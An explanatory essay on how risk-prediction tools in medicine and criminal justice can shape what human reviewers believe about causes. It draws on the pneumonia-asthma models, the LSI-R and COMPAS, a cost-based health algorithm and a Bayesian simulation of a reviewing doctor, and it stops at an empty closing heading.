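# How prediction tools change what their human reviewers believe about causes

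## Prediction, causation and the job of the human reviewer

A prediction tool is software or a scored checklist that estimates how likely an outcome is in a particular case and shows the estimate to someone who has to decide what to do. Judges consult such tools when deciding whether to release a defendant, child welfare agencies use them to choose which families to investigate, and hospitals use them to judge how ill a patient is likely to become. The reviewer is the person with authority to accept, change or reject the tool's advice, and institutions rely on reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes. To do that, reviewers need some idea of what causes the outcome. Those who work with a tool every day may get that idea from the tool itself, which would make their review less independent than it looks.

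### The reviewer as a safeguard

Many reviewers in government are what political scientists call street-level bureaucrats: judges, police officers, social workers and others who apply general policy to individual people. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, writes that they must treat everyone alike yet also respond to the circumstances of each case. Algorithms are meant to be accurate and consistent, but they apply fixed rules and cannot adapt to cases their makers did not foresee. Leaving the final decision with a person seems to give an agency the benefits of both. Green collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend this arrangement, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and describes the reviewer's intended role as quality control.

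"Oversight" here has Green's narrow meaning of human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction, which excludes public task forces and other ways of governing algorithms. The usual name for this arrangement is a "human in the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses that term only for a person who approves each decision, not for one who monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, or one who sets its objectives and reviews overall performance.

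Instructions to reviewers tend to assume that they have grounds to disagree with the tool. The manual for COMPAS, a risk score that American criminal courts use, encourages staff to use their professional judgement and override the computed risk "as appropriate", according to *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024). In Green's reading, the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions such policies describe, and an agency that can point to a reviewer may then feel justified in adopting a faulty tool.

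Reviewers can fail because they lack time, attention or authority. They can also fail because they hold a wrong belief about causes, which they may have got from the tool's output.

### Prediction and intervention

A prediction tool estimates P(Y | X), the chance of an outcome Y among people who have a feature X. Anyone with enough past records can estimate it by counting. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y if someone intervened to bring about X. The two can differ greatly, because a feature may accompany an outcome without causing it.

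A feature can help predict hospital readmission without causing it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model on about 196,000 patients to predict who would return within 30 days of going home. It gave one patient a probability above 90%, and the features that added most to that figure were six drugs from the last hospital visit. One was ondansetron, which treats nausea from chemotherapy. Patients who receive a lot of ondansetron probably do come back more often, but withholding it would hardly keep them out of hospital. The drug is a sign that a patient has cancer and is undergoing aggressive chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues state that the model "is not causal" and leave it to human experts to infer the reasons behind its predictions.

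For most reviewers, the thing they can change is the treatment, in a broad sense that covers detention, a home visit or a hospital bed. Nyberg, Carcassi and Cinà (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, therefore distinguish E(Y | X), the expected outcome for someone with features X, from E(Y | do(A), X), the expected outcome for that person if the decision-maker takes action A. A tool that estimates only the former averages over whatever earlier decision-makers did with similar people:

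P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

The sum runs over the possible actions a. The last factor is the past treatment policy, which is how often people with features X received each action. The number on the screen depends on this policy, and a reviewer who sees only the number cannot separate out the policy's contribution.

### The pneumonia models

The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project on cost-effective health care, which aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, of whom about 11% died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models did well by the usual standards. Among the roughly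 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

All of these patients had been in hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that any model learned from such data had therefore learned to predict death among inpatients, and they named its two outputs "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient" and "admit". Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption needed to use these predictions to decide whom to admit, which was that a patient with a very low chance of dying under hospital care would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they judged such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

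The assumption looked badly wrong for one group of patients. Caruana and colleagues report that a rule-learning program in the project produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals probably admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive care had pushed their death rate below that of other patients.

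Neither account reports how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care, so the explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of practice. It is plausible, and invented figures show how much risk such a pattern can hide. Suppose that 90% of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5% die, and that the other 10% get ordinary care, where 30% die. A tool trained on these records reports a risk of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, below the 11% for patients in general. If the two groups are otherwise alike and the hospital now gives every asthmatic patient ordinary care, 30% of them die.

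Under the old policy, asthma may really have lowered the risk of death, because it got patients into intensive care. The error would have come from using the score to decide on treatment, more than from mistaking a correlation for an effect of asthma, since acting on a low score would have removed the care that made it low. Caruana makes the same point with an insurer. An insurer forecasting deaths to set its prices should keep the asthma pattern because it makes the forecast more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not act on it.

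The project never put its most accurate models into use. On one dataset the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have corrected for it. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. They went ahead with logistic regression, which had also linked asthma to lower risk, because they could find the weight responsible and change it.

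The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model, which graphs each feature's contribution, on the same 14,199 patients. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. The original team had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these also reflect earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before accepting that explanation.

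### Why a reviewer needs causal beliefs

A causal belief is a belief about what would happen to an outcome if something were different. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks*, describe such beliefs as structured mental models that people use to explain, predict and intervene in events. Associations can be enough for prediction, but not for intervention. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain, but holding its needle up would not prevent the rain.

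A reviewer can't decide what to do about a risk from the risk score alone. Nyberg and colleagues describe an oncologist whose tool predicts that a patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, a heavy course of treatment might extend this patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, more of it would probably add only side effects, and palliative care would be kinder. The same prediction can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on what the doctor believes about past treatment and its effects. In the paper's simulations, which use a Bayesian model of the decision-maker, a single mistaken belief of this kind can make outcomes worse than they would be without the tool.

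So the reviewer has to supply the causal account that the prediction lacks, but the tool's display already suggests one. Caruana and colleagues warn that because people can read their models, "it is tempting to interpret them causally", although the graph for a feature may change shape when someone adds or removes another feature and retrains the model. A doctor who sees the line for asthma slope downwards on a risk chart can easily conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia, or at least that asthmatic patients need less care, even if nobody intended the chart to suggest this.

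### Unchecked advice, borrowed theories and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without looking for evidence against it. It produces errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a false alert. Experts are susceptible too, as Green notes in a passage that *Streamlining Software Reviews* quotes. In the pneumonia case, a doctor with automation bias would see "low risk" and send the patient home without opening the chart.

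A doctor might instead open the chart, read the history, confirm the asthma, check the blood gases and consider whether the score makes sense. Over several years with the tool she has come to believe that asthmatic patients do well with pneumonia, so the score makes sense to her and she sends the patient home. She does not have automation bias in the usual sense, because she looked for evidence against the advice, but she judged that evidence by a belief she got from the tool. She might even override the tool and make things worse, by discharging an asthmatic patient whom it had rated a borderline case for admission. Anyone who measured independent judgement by counting overrides would include this one.

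A reviewer can have sound causal beliefs and still lose skill in applying them through lack of practice. A doctor may know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia but, after years of reading scores, be unable to estimate a patient's risk when the system is down. Green reports a wider concern among scholars that algorithms reduce expertise in the agencies that adopt them.

These problems can occur together, and results about decisions alone will often fit more than one of them. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score and reproduced the model's pattern. They may have moved their answers towards the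 score without changing what they believed about defendants, or they may have come to believe something new about who is dangerous. Telling these apart requires asking people about causes or observing what they do once the score is removed. The difference matters in practice because an instruction to check each case more carefully may help reviewers who are not checking, but does little for those whose checks rely on a theory they picked up from the tool.

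An independent check is a review based on reasons and information the tool did not supply, so it can detect the tool's errors. The meeting about the asthma rule was one. The doctors had learned from medicine and from practice that asthma is dangerous and how hospitals treat it, so they recognized that the rule was unsafe for deciding admissions. That knowledge did not help with the patterns in lung disease and chest pain, because the rule learner had not shown them those patterns. The doctors had also gained their knowledge before they had the tool. Doctors who had trained in a hospital that already used such a model, and had watched it rate asthmatic patients as safe year after year, might have found nothing odd in the rule.

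### An order of work for assessing a review

Anyone who sets up such a review, or judges whether one works, should first write down the tool's implied causal theory, because without it there is nothing definite to ask the reviewers about. This theory is what a reader would infer about the causes of the outcome from the tool's inputs, target, explanations and any accompanying recommendations. For the pneumonia models, it would include the claim that a history of asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous.

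Researchers then need to find out whether reviewers believe the tool's causal theory, and whether they believed it before the tool arrived. Agreement with the tool is weak evidence that it changed their beliefs, because a doctor may have reached the same view from experience or a textbook. Adopting a belief from the tool is also not always harmful, since some of what a tool suggests about causes will be true. Researchers therefore also need to test whether reviewers notice when the tool is wrong, including in cases where its theory would hide the reason for the error.

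Such tests give reviewers time to think and have a known right answer. The assessor then has to look at ordinary practice, where caseloads, managers and the fear of blame also affect what reviewers do with a score. The choice of safeguards comes last because it depends on all these findings. A hospital whose doctors skip the chart needs a different remedy from one whose doctors read it closely and have come to believe that asthma protects patients.

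## How to write down the causal theory a tool implies

The manual for a prediction tool rarely sets out a causal theory, so someone assessing the tool has to reconstruct one from what reviewers see. That is usually the score report, the names of the items, the training material and the rules about what to do at each score, though the developers may have much more material. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, presumes from public court files that an American judge receives at most an overall risk score, a score for each category and a few notes from the person who did the assessment. The judge does not see the questionnaire or the scoring guide, and so has to guess from a category's name what it measures.

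The written theory should be a list of causal claims, because reviewers act on them. The list should include "If this man gave up his criminal friends, he would be less likely to offend," but not "People with criminal friends have more rearrests," which a reviewer could accept without believing anything about causes.

### Five questions

1. Which recorded outcome stands for the harm? A tool can learn to predict only what somebody wrote down. Readers easily treat the record as the harm itself, and then assume that whatever predicts the record also produces the harm.
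2. Which inputs does the tool use, and what names do they have? Readers will assume that a listed input matters. Its name may also suggest how it works, as "poor self-control" does and "three late payments" does not.
3. Which plausible causes are missing? Readers may take a missing factor for an unimportant one. It may be missing because nobody recorded it, because the agency cannot change it, or because nearly everyone in the data shares it.
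4. What past treatment policy shaped the records? Earlier decisions can affect both the outcome and the inputs. A reader who does not know about those decisions will credit their effects to the person.
5. What action does the agency attach to each score? Every action rests on some claim about what works. Sending high scorers to treatment assumes that treatment lowers their risk, while detaining them assumes only that they cannot offend in the community while they are locked up.

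The question about inputs needs extra care when the tool displays feature attributions, which show how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built small artificial datasets in which they knew every cause, and compared a standard attribution method with the true effects of changing each feature. The method gave a high importance score to a feature that was caused by the outcome, although changing that feature would not have changed the outcome. In another dataset, one feature affected the outcome only through a second feature. Because the model had the second feature as an input, it hardly needed the first, and the method rated the first as unimportant even though changing it would have had a large effect. A feature's importance score is therefore weak evidence of whether the feature is a cause.

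### A recidivism instrument

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) is a good worked example because much of its content is public. The criminologist Donald Andrews and the psychologist James Bonta developed it for Canadian probationers. Karp lists 16 American states whose courts have considered it at sentencing. An interviewer talks to the offender and scores 54 equally weighted items in ten categories.

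Courts are concerned with new crime, but the data often record arrests. *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* (Pruss, 2021) describes recidivism tools in general as estimating the risk of rearrest. An arrest depends on the police as well as the suspect, so the data count offenders who are never caught as successes and innocent people who are arrested as failures. The choice of record also affects which factors look important. The developers of the LSI-R and COMPAS both cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Gendreau and colleagues on what predicts reoffending. Karp points out that it pooled studies with different outcome measures, including arrests, convictions, imprisonment and parole violations, and that the risk factors correlated more strongly with imprisonment than with convictions or parole violations.

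The inputs include "unfavorable attitude toward convention", "some criminal acquaintances" and "criminal family/spouse". These concern the offender and the people close to him, and several of the names are already judgements of character. Training material can add such a judgement to an item with a neutral name. *Fetal alcohol spectrum disorder and Risk-Need-Responsivity Model*, a guide for practitioners, explains a high score on *criminal history* as "reflective of low self-regulation", though a long record could equally reflect living on a heavily policed street. The attitude item is also hard to score. In a Pennsylvania study that Karp cites, assessors agreed on it 72% of the time, below the 80% that the state's parole board regarded as the minimum.

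Andrews and Bonta put eight factors at the centre of their account of crime. *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model* (Fazel, Hurton and colleagues, 2024) lists them as criminal history, antisocial personality, attitudes that favour crime, associates who favour crime, family and marriage, leisure, school and work, and substance abuse. The list omits policing and housing. The LSI-R includes a person's accommodation, but only as another fact about the individual. *From risky individuals to risky systems* also describes the model as centred on the individual and the immediate context, and proposes adding levels for risks that come from services and from social structure.

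Leaving out policing could mislead a reader badly. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, take an example from the researchers Prins and Reich in which intensive policing causes rearrests and also causes resentment of the police, which the tool records as "antisocial cognition". Some invented figures show the result. Suppose that half of a group of probationers live under heavy policing, where the police rearrest 60% of them, and half under light policing, where they rearrest 20%. Under heavy policing 70% of people score high on antisocial attitudes, and under light policing 20% do. Within each area, attitude makes no difference to the chance of rearrest. For the group as a whole the rearrest rates are then:

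High attitude score: (0.7 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%) / 0.9 ≈ 51%

Low attitude score: (0.3 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%) / 1.1 ≈ 31%

The attitude score is a useful predictor, but a course that eliminated everyone's resentment would leave the overall rearrest rate at 40%. If the tool also recorded how heavily each area was policed, the attitude score would no longer improve its predictions. This example is hypothetical, and real attitudes may well have some effect on crime.

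The justice system's past treatment of a person also affects the LSI-R through its inputs. Palo Alto University summarizes a 2019 study in which Prins followed 503 boys into early adulthood. After each arrest, a boy tended to show more antisocial attitudes, behaviour and friendships, all of which such tools score. Convictions had a similar but smaller effect. The arrests were not random, so boys who were already changing may have been arrested more often. Still, an effect in this direction is plausible, and Barabas and colleagues add that imprisonment weakens family ties and job prospects, which are also on the list of eight. In Columbia Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, Prins concludes that current tools cannot fully separate a person's propensities from the fact that the justice system has already criminalized him.

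The last question is what action follows from a score. The LSI-R's developers intended it to match the level of service to the level of risk, and its reports recommend how an institution should classify the offender. High scorers get priority for treatment. A court may respond to the same score differently, such as with a longer sentence, and a reader would then infer a different causal theory.

For an agency that uses the LSI-R to assign treatment, the answers give roughly this theory:

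- A rearrest happens because the person has committed another crime.
- Crime comes from a person's attitudes, personality, companions, family life, work, leisure and drug use.
- Changing these would reduce crime even if policing and housing stayed the same.
- A person's record and attitudes show what he is like, and owe little to how police and courts have treated him.
- Intensive treatment does the most good for people with the highest scores.

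Some of these claims may be true, and Andrews and Bonta would defend a version of several. Writing them down separately lets an assessor see which ones are supported by evidence and ask reviewers about each.

### The dispute over criminogenic needs

"Criminogenic" means producing crime, so the term "criminogenic need" already contains a causal claim. Barabas and colleagues trace the term's background through four generations of tools. In the 1920s, professionals made semi-structured clinical assessments. From the 1970s, statistical tools used facts such as age and criminal history, which predicted well but gave an agency nothing to treat. A third generation added changeable items such as employment and substance abuse, called criminogenic needs, and by the 1990s a fourth had added items on how a person responds to treatment. Many of the changeable items predicted less well than the fixed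 ones, but developers wanted them because they gave practitioners something to work on. A reader who doesn't know this could easily assume that an item is on the form because it is a strong cause of crime.

The risk-need-responsivity school, which follows Andrews and Bonta, treats criminogenic needs as things to change. Its risk principle is to give the most intensive treatment to the people most likely to reoffend. Its need principle is to target those people's criminogenic needs, and its responsivity principle covers how to deliver the treatment, mainly through cognitive and social learning methods. In *Dynamic Risk Factors and Constructing Explanations of Offending*, Heffernan, Ward and colleagues quote Bonta and Andrews's 2017 statement that need factors "inform interventions that reduce criminal behavior by identifying the targets of treatment".

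The school's best evidence would be that people reoffend less after programmes aimed at these needs. Fazel and colleagues found three meta-analyses of such programmes, with odds ratios from 1.1 to 2.7 in their favour, where 1 would mean no difference. The highest figure came from a meta-analysis with possible authorship bias, and all three scored poorly, between 0 and 2 on a seven-point quality scale. Even a large, well-proven effect would not show which need mattered when a programme works on several at once, or whether something else about the programme reduced reoffending. Fazel and colleagues list "conflation of prediction with causality" among the faults of this literature. The results give some support to treating high-risk offenders, but they do not show that any particular item on the form causes reoffending.

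Heffernan, Ward and colleagues doubt that the items are the kind of thing that can be a cause. They regard the items as red flags, similar to symptoms, which show that something is wrong without explaining it. One of their examples is "intimacy deficits", a predictor of sexual reoffending. The label covers both people who long for closeness and people who avoid it, who may need different treatment. It mixes circumstances, behaviour and states of mind. It could refer to something at almost any level, from hormones to social norms, and what counts as a deficit depends partly on the offence that brought the person to attention.

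Heffernan and colleagues also checked the items against the guidelines that Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding when a risk factor for a disease is a cause. In their view, the items meet some of these guidelines, since they are associated with reoffending across groups of offenders and come before it. But the items do not reliably rise and fall with reoffending rates, and nobody has tied them to a definite mechanism. Smoking meets the guidelines much better as a cause of lung cancer. Heffernan and colleagues would still keep the items, but they propose taking each one apart to look for the causal processes inside it and building an explanation from those.

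Karp's objection starts with how weakly individual factors correlate with reoffending. A correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. In the Gendreau meta-analysis, no single factor exceeded 0.18, apart from a weighted figure of 0.21 for companions. A 2013 study by Caudy and colleagues covered two samples totalling 24,972 people with LSI-R scores. Antisocial attitudes correlated with reoffending at 0.14 and 0.01 in the two samples. Criminal history alone correlated at 0.24 and 0.17, slightly better than the total LSI-R score. Karp concludes that agencies should stop scoring attitudes and associations unless they can do it soundly, lawfully and in a way that gives a court more information than a written description would.

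Karp also says that a weakly correlated factor is a poor target for treatment, but a weak correlation doesn't rule out a cause. Barabas and colleagues report an argument by Prins and Reich that if nearly everyone who enters the justice system has lived with some structural disadvantage, that disadvantage cannot help tell them apart, however much crime it causes. On this view, Andrews and Bonta confuse the causes of crime with the causes of differences between individuals when they dismiss as a myth the idea that crime has its roots in inequality. Karp's other claim, that nobody has shown these items to be causes, is much safer.

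Barabas and colleagues propose that researchers stop using these tools mainly for prediction and study what would reduce crime. Machine learning could still pick out promising factors, but researchers would then test interventions on them, preferably by assigning people at random. They cite a trial in Philadelphia in which low-intensity supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than high-intensity supervision did. Such a trial tests the action attached to a score, which measuring predictive accuracy does not. Trials are also slow and hard to arrange. A survey that Barabas and colleagues cite found that only 16% of evaluated interventions in American criminal justice had undergone a randomized experiment.

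They put much of the blame on regression, the statistical method behind most of the tools, but researchers also use regression to estimate causal effects when the study design is suitable. The tools' real weakness is that their developers designed the underlying studies to forecast reoffending. An agency can't learn from such studies what would happen if it changed someone's attitudes or friends.

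An assessor who writes down a claim such as "changing this man's attitudes would make him less likely to offend" should mark it as disputed. The claim may be true, but the tool's accuracy is little evidence for it.

### A tool that predicted cost

In one health care example, the problem was almost entirely in the recorded outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. It used predicted future health care costs as a measure of need. Sicker people generally cost more, but spending also depends on whether people get care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* explains that Black patients typically cost less because they are less likely to seek or receive care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower risk scores than their health warranted. Obermeyer and colleagues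 calculated that correcting the problem would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

Checking the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed this. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, but cost was the wrong thing to predict.

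The five questions quickly reveal the problem. The tool uses cost as a measure of illness. It ignores access to care as an explanation for low spending, and past undertreatment made patients look healthier in the records than they were. The agency gives extra help to high scorers. The implied theory is that people cost little because they are well, and that the patients who will cost most would benefit most from extra help. A doctor who believed this could carefully review a Black patient's file, see few visits and prescriptions, and take them as confirmation of the low score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that undertreatment could produce such a score. That is conjecture, and Obermeyer and colleagues warned that their results came from one algorithm at one medical centre. Clinical tools also often lack information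 about past treatment.

An assessor can use a question from the checklist for predictive models, which is whether the prediction target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". The checklist also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis were significant predictors. Like the nausea drug in the readmission model, these predictors only indicate a type of patient, in this case people who use a lot of health care.

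### Whether a purely predictive tool has a theory

A developer might object to writing down a causal theory at all, because the model finds patterns that help forecast an outcome and contains no claim about why they hold. Many developers say this openly. They would say that anyone who finds a causal theory in the output has added it themselves.

The weights in a regression equation are not causal claims, but reviewers see a report rather than the equation. Someone has chosen the report's headings, named its items and perhaps recommended a course of action, and the reviewers have to decide what to do about a person. COMPAS shows that a disclaimer may not help much. It has four risk scales and nineteen need scales, and its guide for practitioners states that the need scales "are not meant to be predictive". Yet the sample report that Karp reproduces is titled "Risk Assessment", lists the needs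 under "Criminogenic and Needs Profile", and grades them with words such as "probable" and "highly probable".

Some people in court have read the scales the way these labels suggest. Karp quotes a speaker at a Wisconsin sentencing who described the needs COMPAS identifies as those "most likely to affect future criminal behavior". A defence brief in another case cited a man's personality and anger scores as evidence that he was unlikely to reoffend. Karp calls this a rational inference from the reports, and sees no reason to think judges read the guide.

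Her examples show that such readings occur, but not how common they are. They also don't show that COMPAS was the source of the belief. The idea that bad attitudes lead to crime is much older than the software, and a judge may have already believed it before using the software. The brief about personality and anger treats the scores as predictors, which is a mistake about forecasting and need not involve a belief about causes.

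The objection does limit the method. Two reviewers can infer different theories from the same report, and a tool that shows only a number, without inputs or advice, gives them less to work with. An assessor's list is therefore a hypothesis about what reviewers will come to believe. The assessor could find where interpretations differ by asking several people who did not build the tool to answer the five questions separately.

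### Domain distortion

A tool can also affect what reviewers think a decision is for. Pruss calls this "domain distortion", meaning that a tool influences the concepts, assumptions and aims that people take for granted in the field where they use it. She distinguishes this from the more familiar complaint that a tool's predictions are biased, and even a tool with unbiased predictions could cause it.

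She argues that sentencing tools distort the domain in two ways. First, she says, using them to remove judges' discretion and make sentences consistent presupposes legal formalism, the view that law has a single correct meaning that a judge can find and apply. Many legal scholars reject formalism and hold that judging always involves interpretation. A risk tool, however, gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, even if the world or the defendant's situation has changed.

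Her other argument concerns the purpose of punishment. COMPAS uses information about schooling, family relationships and social and economic circumstances, none of which is part of the crime. Letting these affect a sentence makes sense if the aim is to prevent future crime, but not if it is to give offenders what they deserve. The commission that drafted the American federal sentencing guidelines included criminal history but excluded traits such as age and race, which it thought had little moral significance, even where they predicted reoffending. Pruss also says that risk tools make deciding guilt and choosing a punishment less distinct, because they base the sentence for a present offence partly on a forecast of future guilt.

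These are philosophical arguments about what using a tool presupposes, and Pruss did not observe judges changing their minds. She leaves it to empirical research to establish how much the score influences the final sentence, since a judge who ignores it is not reasoning mechanically. She also leaves to that research how much judges already considered future crime before the tools arrived. The law had long allowed them to consider it based on clinical opinion, so the tools may have made an old practice more explicit without changing it much.

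An assessor can record the tool's implied aim beside its causal claims, for example as "the main purpose of this sentence is to prevent the next crime". Questions about causes alone would miss this aim. A judge might reject everything the LSI-R implies about attitudes and friends, and argue from other evidence that the defendant will not reoffend. She would still have let the likelihood of reoffending decide the sentence. Only a comparison with her earlier sentencing, before she had the tool, could show whether she got that idea from it.

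## How one prediction can change a careful reviewer's view of what works

A reviewer can draw conclusions about a treatment even from a tool that shows only a number, with no inputs or advice. The number reflects what happened to past patients whom doctors treated, so it holds some information about how well the treatment worked. A careful reviewer can try to infer this and end up with a wrong belief. Nyberg and colleagues' 2-Step Agent is a mathematical model of this kind of learning.

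In a variation on their oncologist example, the doctor first believes that patients like hers survive 6 to 12 months with treatment, and that the tool learned from treated patients. The tool again predicts two months. She could conclude that some patients in the training data went untreated, in which case treatment might still help her patient, or that the treatment works less well than she thought, and decide against it. She can't tell from the prediction which conclusion is right.

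### The two steps

The simulated reviewer is Bayesian, meaning that she gives each belief a probability and updates it by the rules of probability when she gets new evidence. Her belief before the evidence is called a prior. She never sees the training data or the tool's formula, but she knows from the documentation what kind of model the tool is, which inputs it uses, how many patients it was trained on, and that it ignores treatment.

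The reviewer has prior beliefs about four things: what past patients were like, how doctors treated them, how long they would have lived without the treatment, and how much the treatment adds to that. In step one, she sees a new patient's features and the tool's prediction. She considers which combinations of these four things would have produced training data that led to this prediction, and gives those combinations more weight.

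In step two she uses the revised beliefs to compare two treatments, a₁ and a₂, for this patient:

E(Y | X, do(A = a₁)) − E(Y | X, do(A = a₂))

She chooses a₁ if the expected difference exceeds some threshold. To test whether the tool helps, the researchers compare the patient's true expected outcome under this choice with the outcome when she skips step one and decides from her priors.

Other researchers had already modelled Bayesian users of predictions. In a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues, which Nyberg and colleagues discuss, the user has beliefs only about how reliable the prediction is. The 2-Step Agent also learns about the patients and the treatment, which is where errors can arise.

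Reasoning backwards is hard to compute because the reviewer has to consider every set of patients the tool might have learned from. With 1,000 patients and three quantities for each, there are 3,000 unknowns. Nyberg and colleagues proved that when the tool is a linear regression with one input, four random quantities can replace all 3,000 without changing what the reviewer should infer. That made it practical to run the main experiments 24,400 times.

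### The simulated clinic

In the main experiment X is a patient's body weight, A is the dose of chemotherapy and Y is survival in months. Weights average 80, with a standard deviation of 10. Two equations describe what happened to past patients:

A = 0.125X + N, where N varies from patient to patient and averages 2

Y = 12 − 0.1X + 1·A + a little noise

Past doctors gave heavier patients larger doses. Each unit of weight shortens survival by 0.1 months, and each unit of dose adds one month. The reviewer chooses between doses of 10 and 20, and gives 20 only if she expects the larger dose to add more than 5 months. The larger dose adds 10 months for every patient, so 20 is always the right choice.

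The tool predicts survival from weight alone. Substituting the dose equation into the survival equation gives the formula that it learns, apart from sampling error:

Y = 14 + 0.025X

This formula predicts that heavier patients live slightly longer, although weight itself shortens survival in the simulated clinic. Heavier patients received larger doses, which more than made up for the harm from their weight, as intensive care may have done for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

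### A worked example

Take a patient with a weight of 80. The tool predicts 14 + 0.025 × 80 = 16 months. The simulated reviewer knows the 12 and the −0.1 in the survival equation, so she can work out that such a patient would live 12 − 8 = 4 months with no treatment. Treatment must have given similar patients the other 12 months:

12 months = effect per unit of dose × average past dose

This is one equation with two unknowns. To get the effect, she has to supply the past dose from her own beliefs.

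The figures below come from a simplified calculation that holds the reviewer's belief about past dosing fixed, leaves out her prior about the effect, and treats the prediction as exactly 16 months.

| Past dose she believes in | Effect she infers, per unit | Gain she expects from the higher dose | Dose she gives | Patient's true expected survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 12 months | 20 | 24 months |
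| 12 (the truth) | 1.0 | 10 months | 20 | 24 months |
| 30 | 0.4 | 4 months | 10 | 14 months |

The reviewer who assumes a past dose of 30 concludes that chemotherapy can't be very effective if so much of it gave only 12 months. Without the prediction, she would have relied on her prior, which is right on average in the simulation, so she would have expected the higher dose to add 10 months and given it. Her patient loses those 10 months because she saw the prediction, even though it was accurate and the tool recommended nothing. In the full simulation, which drops these simplifications, she made the same choices for a patient of this weight with a poor prognosis. She gave the higher dose if she assumed past doses of about 10 and the lower one if she assumed about 30.

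Her mistake about dosing changes her decision only if it is large. She must believe that past patients received 24 units, twice the true figure, before the effect she infers falls to 0.5 and the expected gain no longer exceeds 5 months. If her mistake is smaller, her estimate of the effect is wrong, but she still treats the patient correctly.

### Results of the simulations

In the full simulation, the reviewer starts with priors centred on the truth, and the researchers move the centre of one prior at a time. They run each setting 50 times, each with a new training set of 1,000 patients, a newly fitted tool and a new patient.

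When the reviewer was wrong only about the treatment effect, the prediction largely corrected her belief across a wide range of starting beliefs. Suppose she thinks each unit of dose adds 0.3 months. Without the prediction, she would expect the higher dose to add 3 months and would not give it. But if she correctly believes that similar patients received about 12 units, a prediction of 16 months implies an effect of 1 month per unit, and she changes her mind. A well-informed reviewer can thus learn the true treatment effect from a forecast that contains no information about individual treatments. Her patients benefit when her original belief would have led her to withhold the higher dose.

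A wrong belief about the past treatment policy had the opposite effect. Her estimate of the treatment effect was correct at first, but became less accurate as she tried to explain why the prediction differed from the one she expected. With some of these prior beliefs, her patients did worse than they would have without the tool. She could also become more certain of the wrong estimate than she had been of the correct one.

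Mistakes about survival without treatment also distorted her estimate, but Nyberg and colleagues found that only very extreme ones changed a decision. In the worked example, she would have to think that an untreated patient lives more than 10 months instead of 4. That is an enormous error in the simulation, where she begins almost certain of untreated survival, but a real doctor could easily be that wrong about an illness that nobody leaves untreated.

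A mistaken belief about past patients did no harm as long as the tool was well-specified, meaning that its formula had the right form for the data. It became harmful when the researchers removed the regression's intercept, the constant term that is 14 in the formula above. Without it, the line has to pass through zero, so its slope depends on how heavy the past patients were. In the worked example, the tool would then predict about 15.8 months. A reviewer who thought that past patients had an average weight of 50, instead of 80, would infer an effect of about 0.4 and give the lower dose, even if she knew the dosing rule exactly. So a reviewer needs to know more about a tool's training data when the tool is badly specified.

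Real tools use many inputs, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 patient characteristics. The number of characteristics made almost no difference. They suspect this is because 1,000 training patients are plenty for a model of that size, but they did not test this.

### Why better predictions do not solve the problem

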